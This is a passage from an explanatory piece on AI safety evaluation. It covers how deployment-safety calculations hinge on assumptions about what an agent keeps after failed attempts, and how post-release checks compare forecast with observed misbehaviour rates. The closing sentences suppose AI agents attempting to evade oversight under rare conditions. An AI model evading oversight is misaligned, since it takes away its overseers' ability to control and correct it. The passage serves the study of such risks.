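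A more basic criticism is that these calculations give precise answers based on assumptions nobody can check. The DeepMind reanalysis partly confirms this, since changing one assumption reduced the certified deployment from 169 attempts to 10. But leaving out the calculation wouldn't remove the assumption, because a company that treats 40 failed trials as reassuring has already assumed something about what the agent keeps after a failure. Reporting both figures at least shows that changing the assumption affects the result more than adding ten trials at each milestone would if the agent keeps its progress.

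Developers can also check some assumptions after release if they publish the expected rate of each kind of misbehaviour and then compare it with the rate in use, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4. If the forecast is accurate for short conversations but too low for long ones, the rates from the tests probably don't apply to the states that long runs reach. Such checks work best for behaviour that is common enough to count and mild enough to tolerate. A method that forecasts rude replies accurately might still fail for attempts to evade oversight, which may depend on rare conditions that produce no rude replies.
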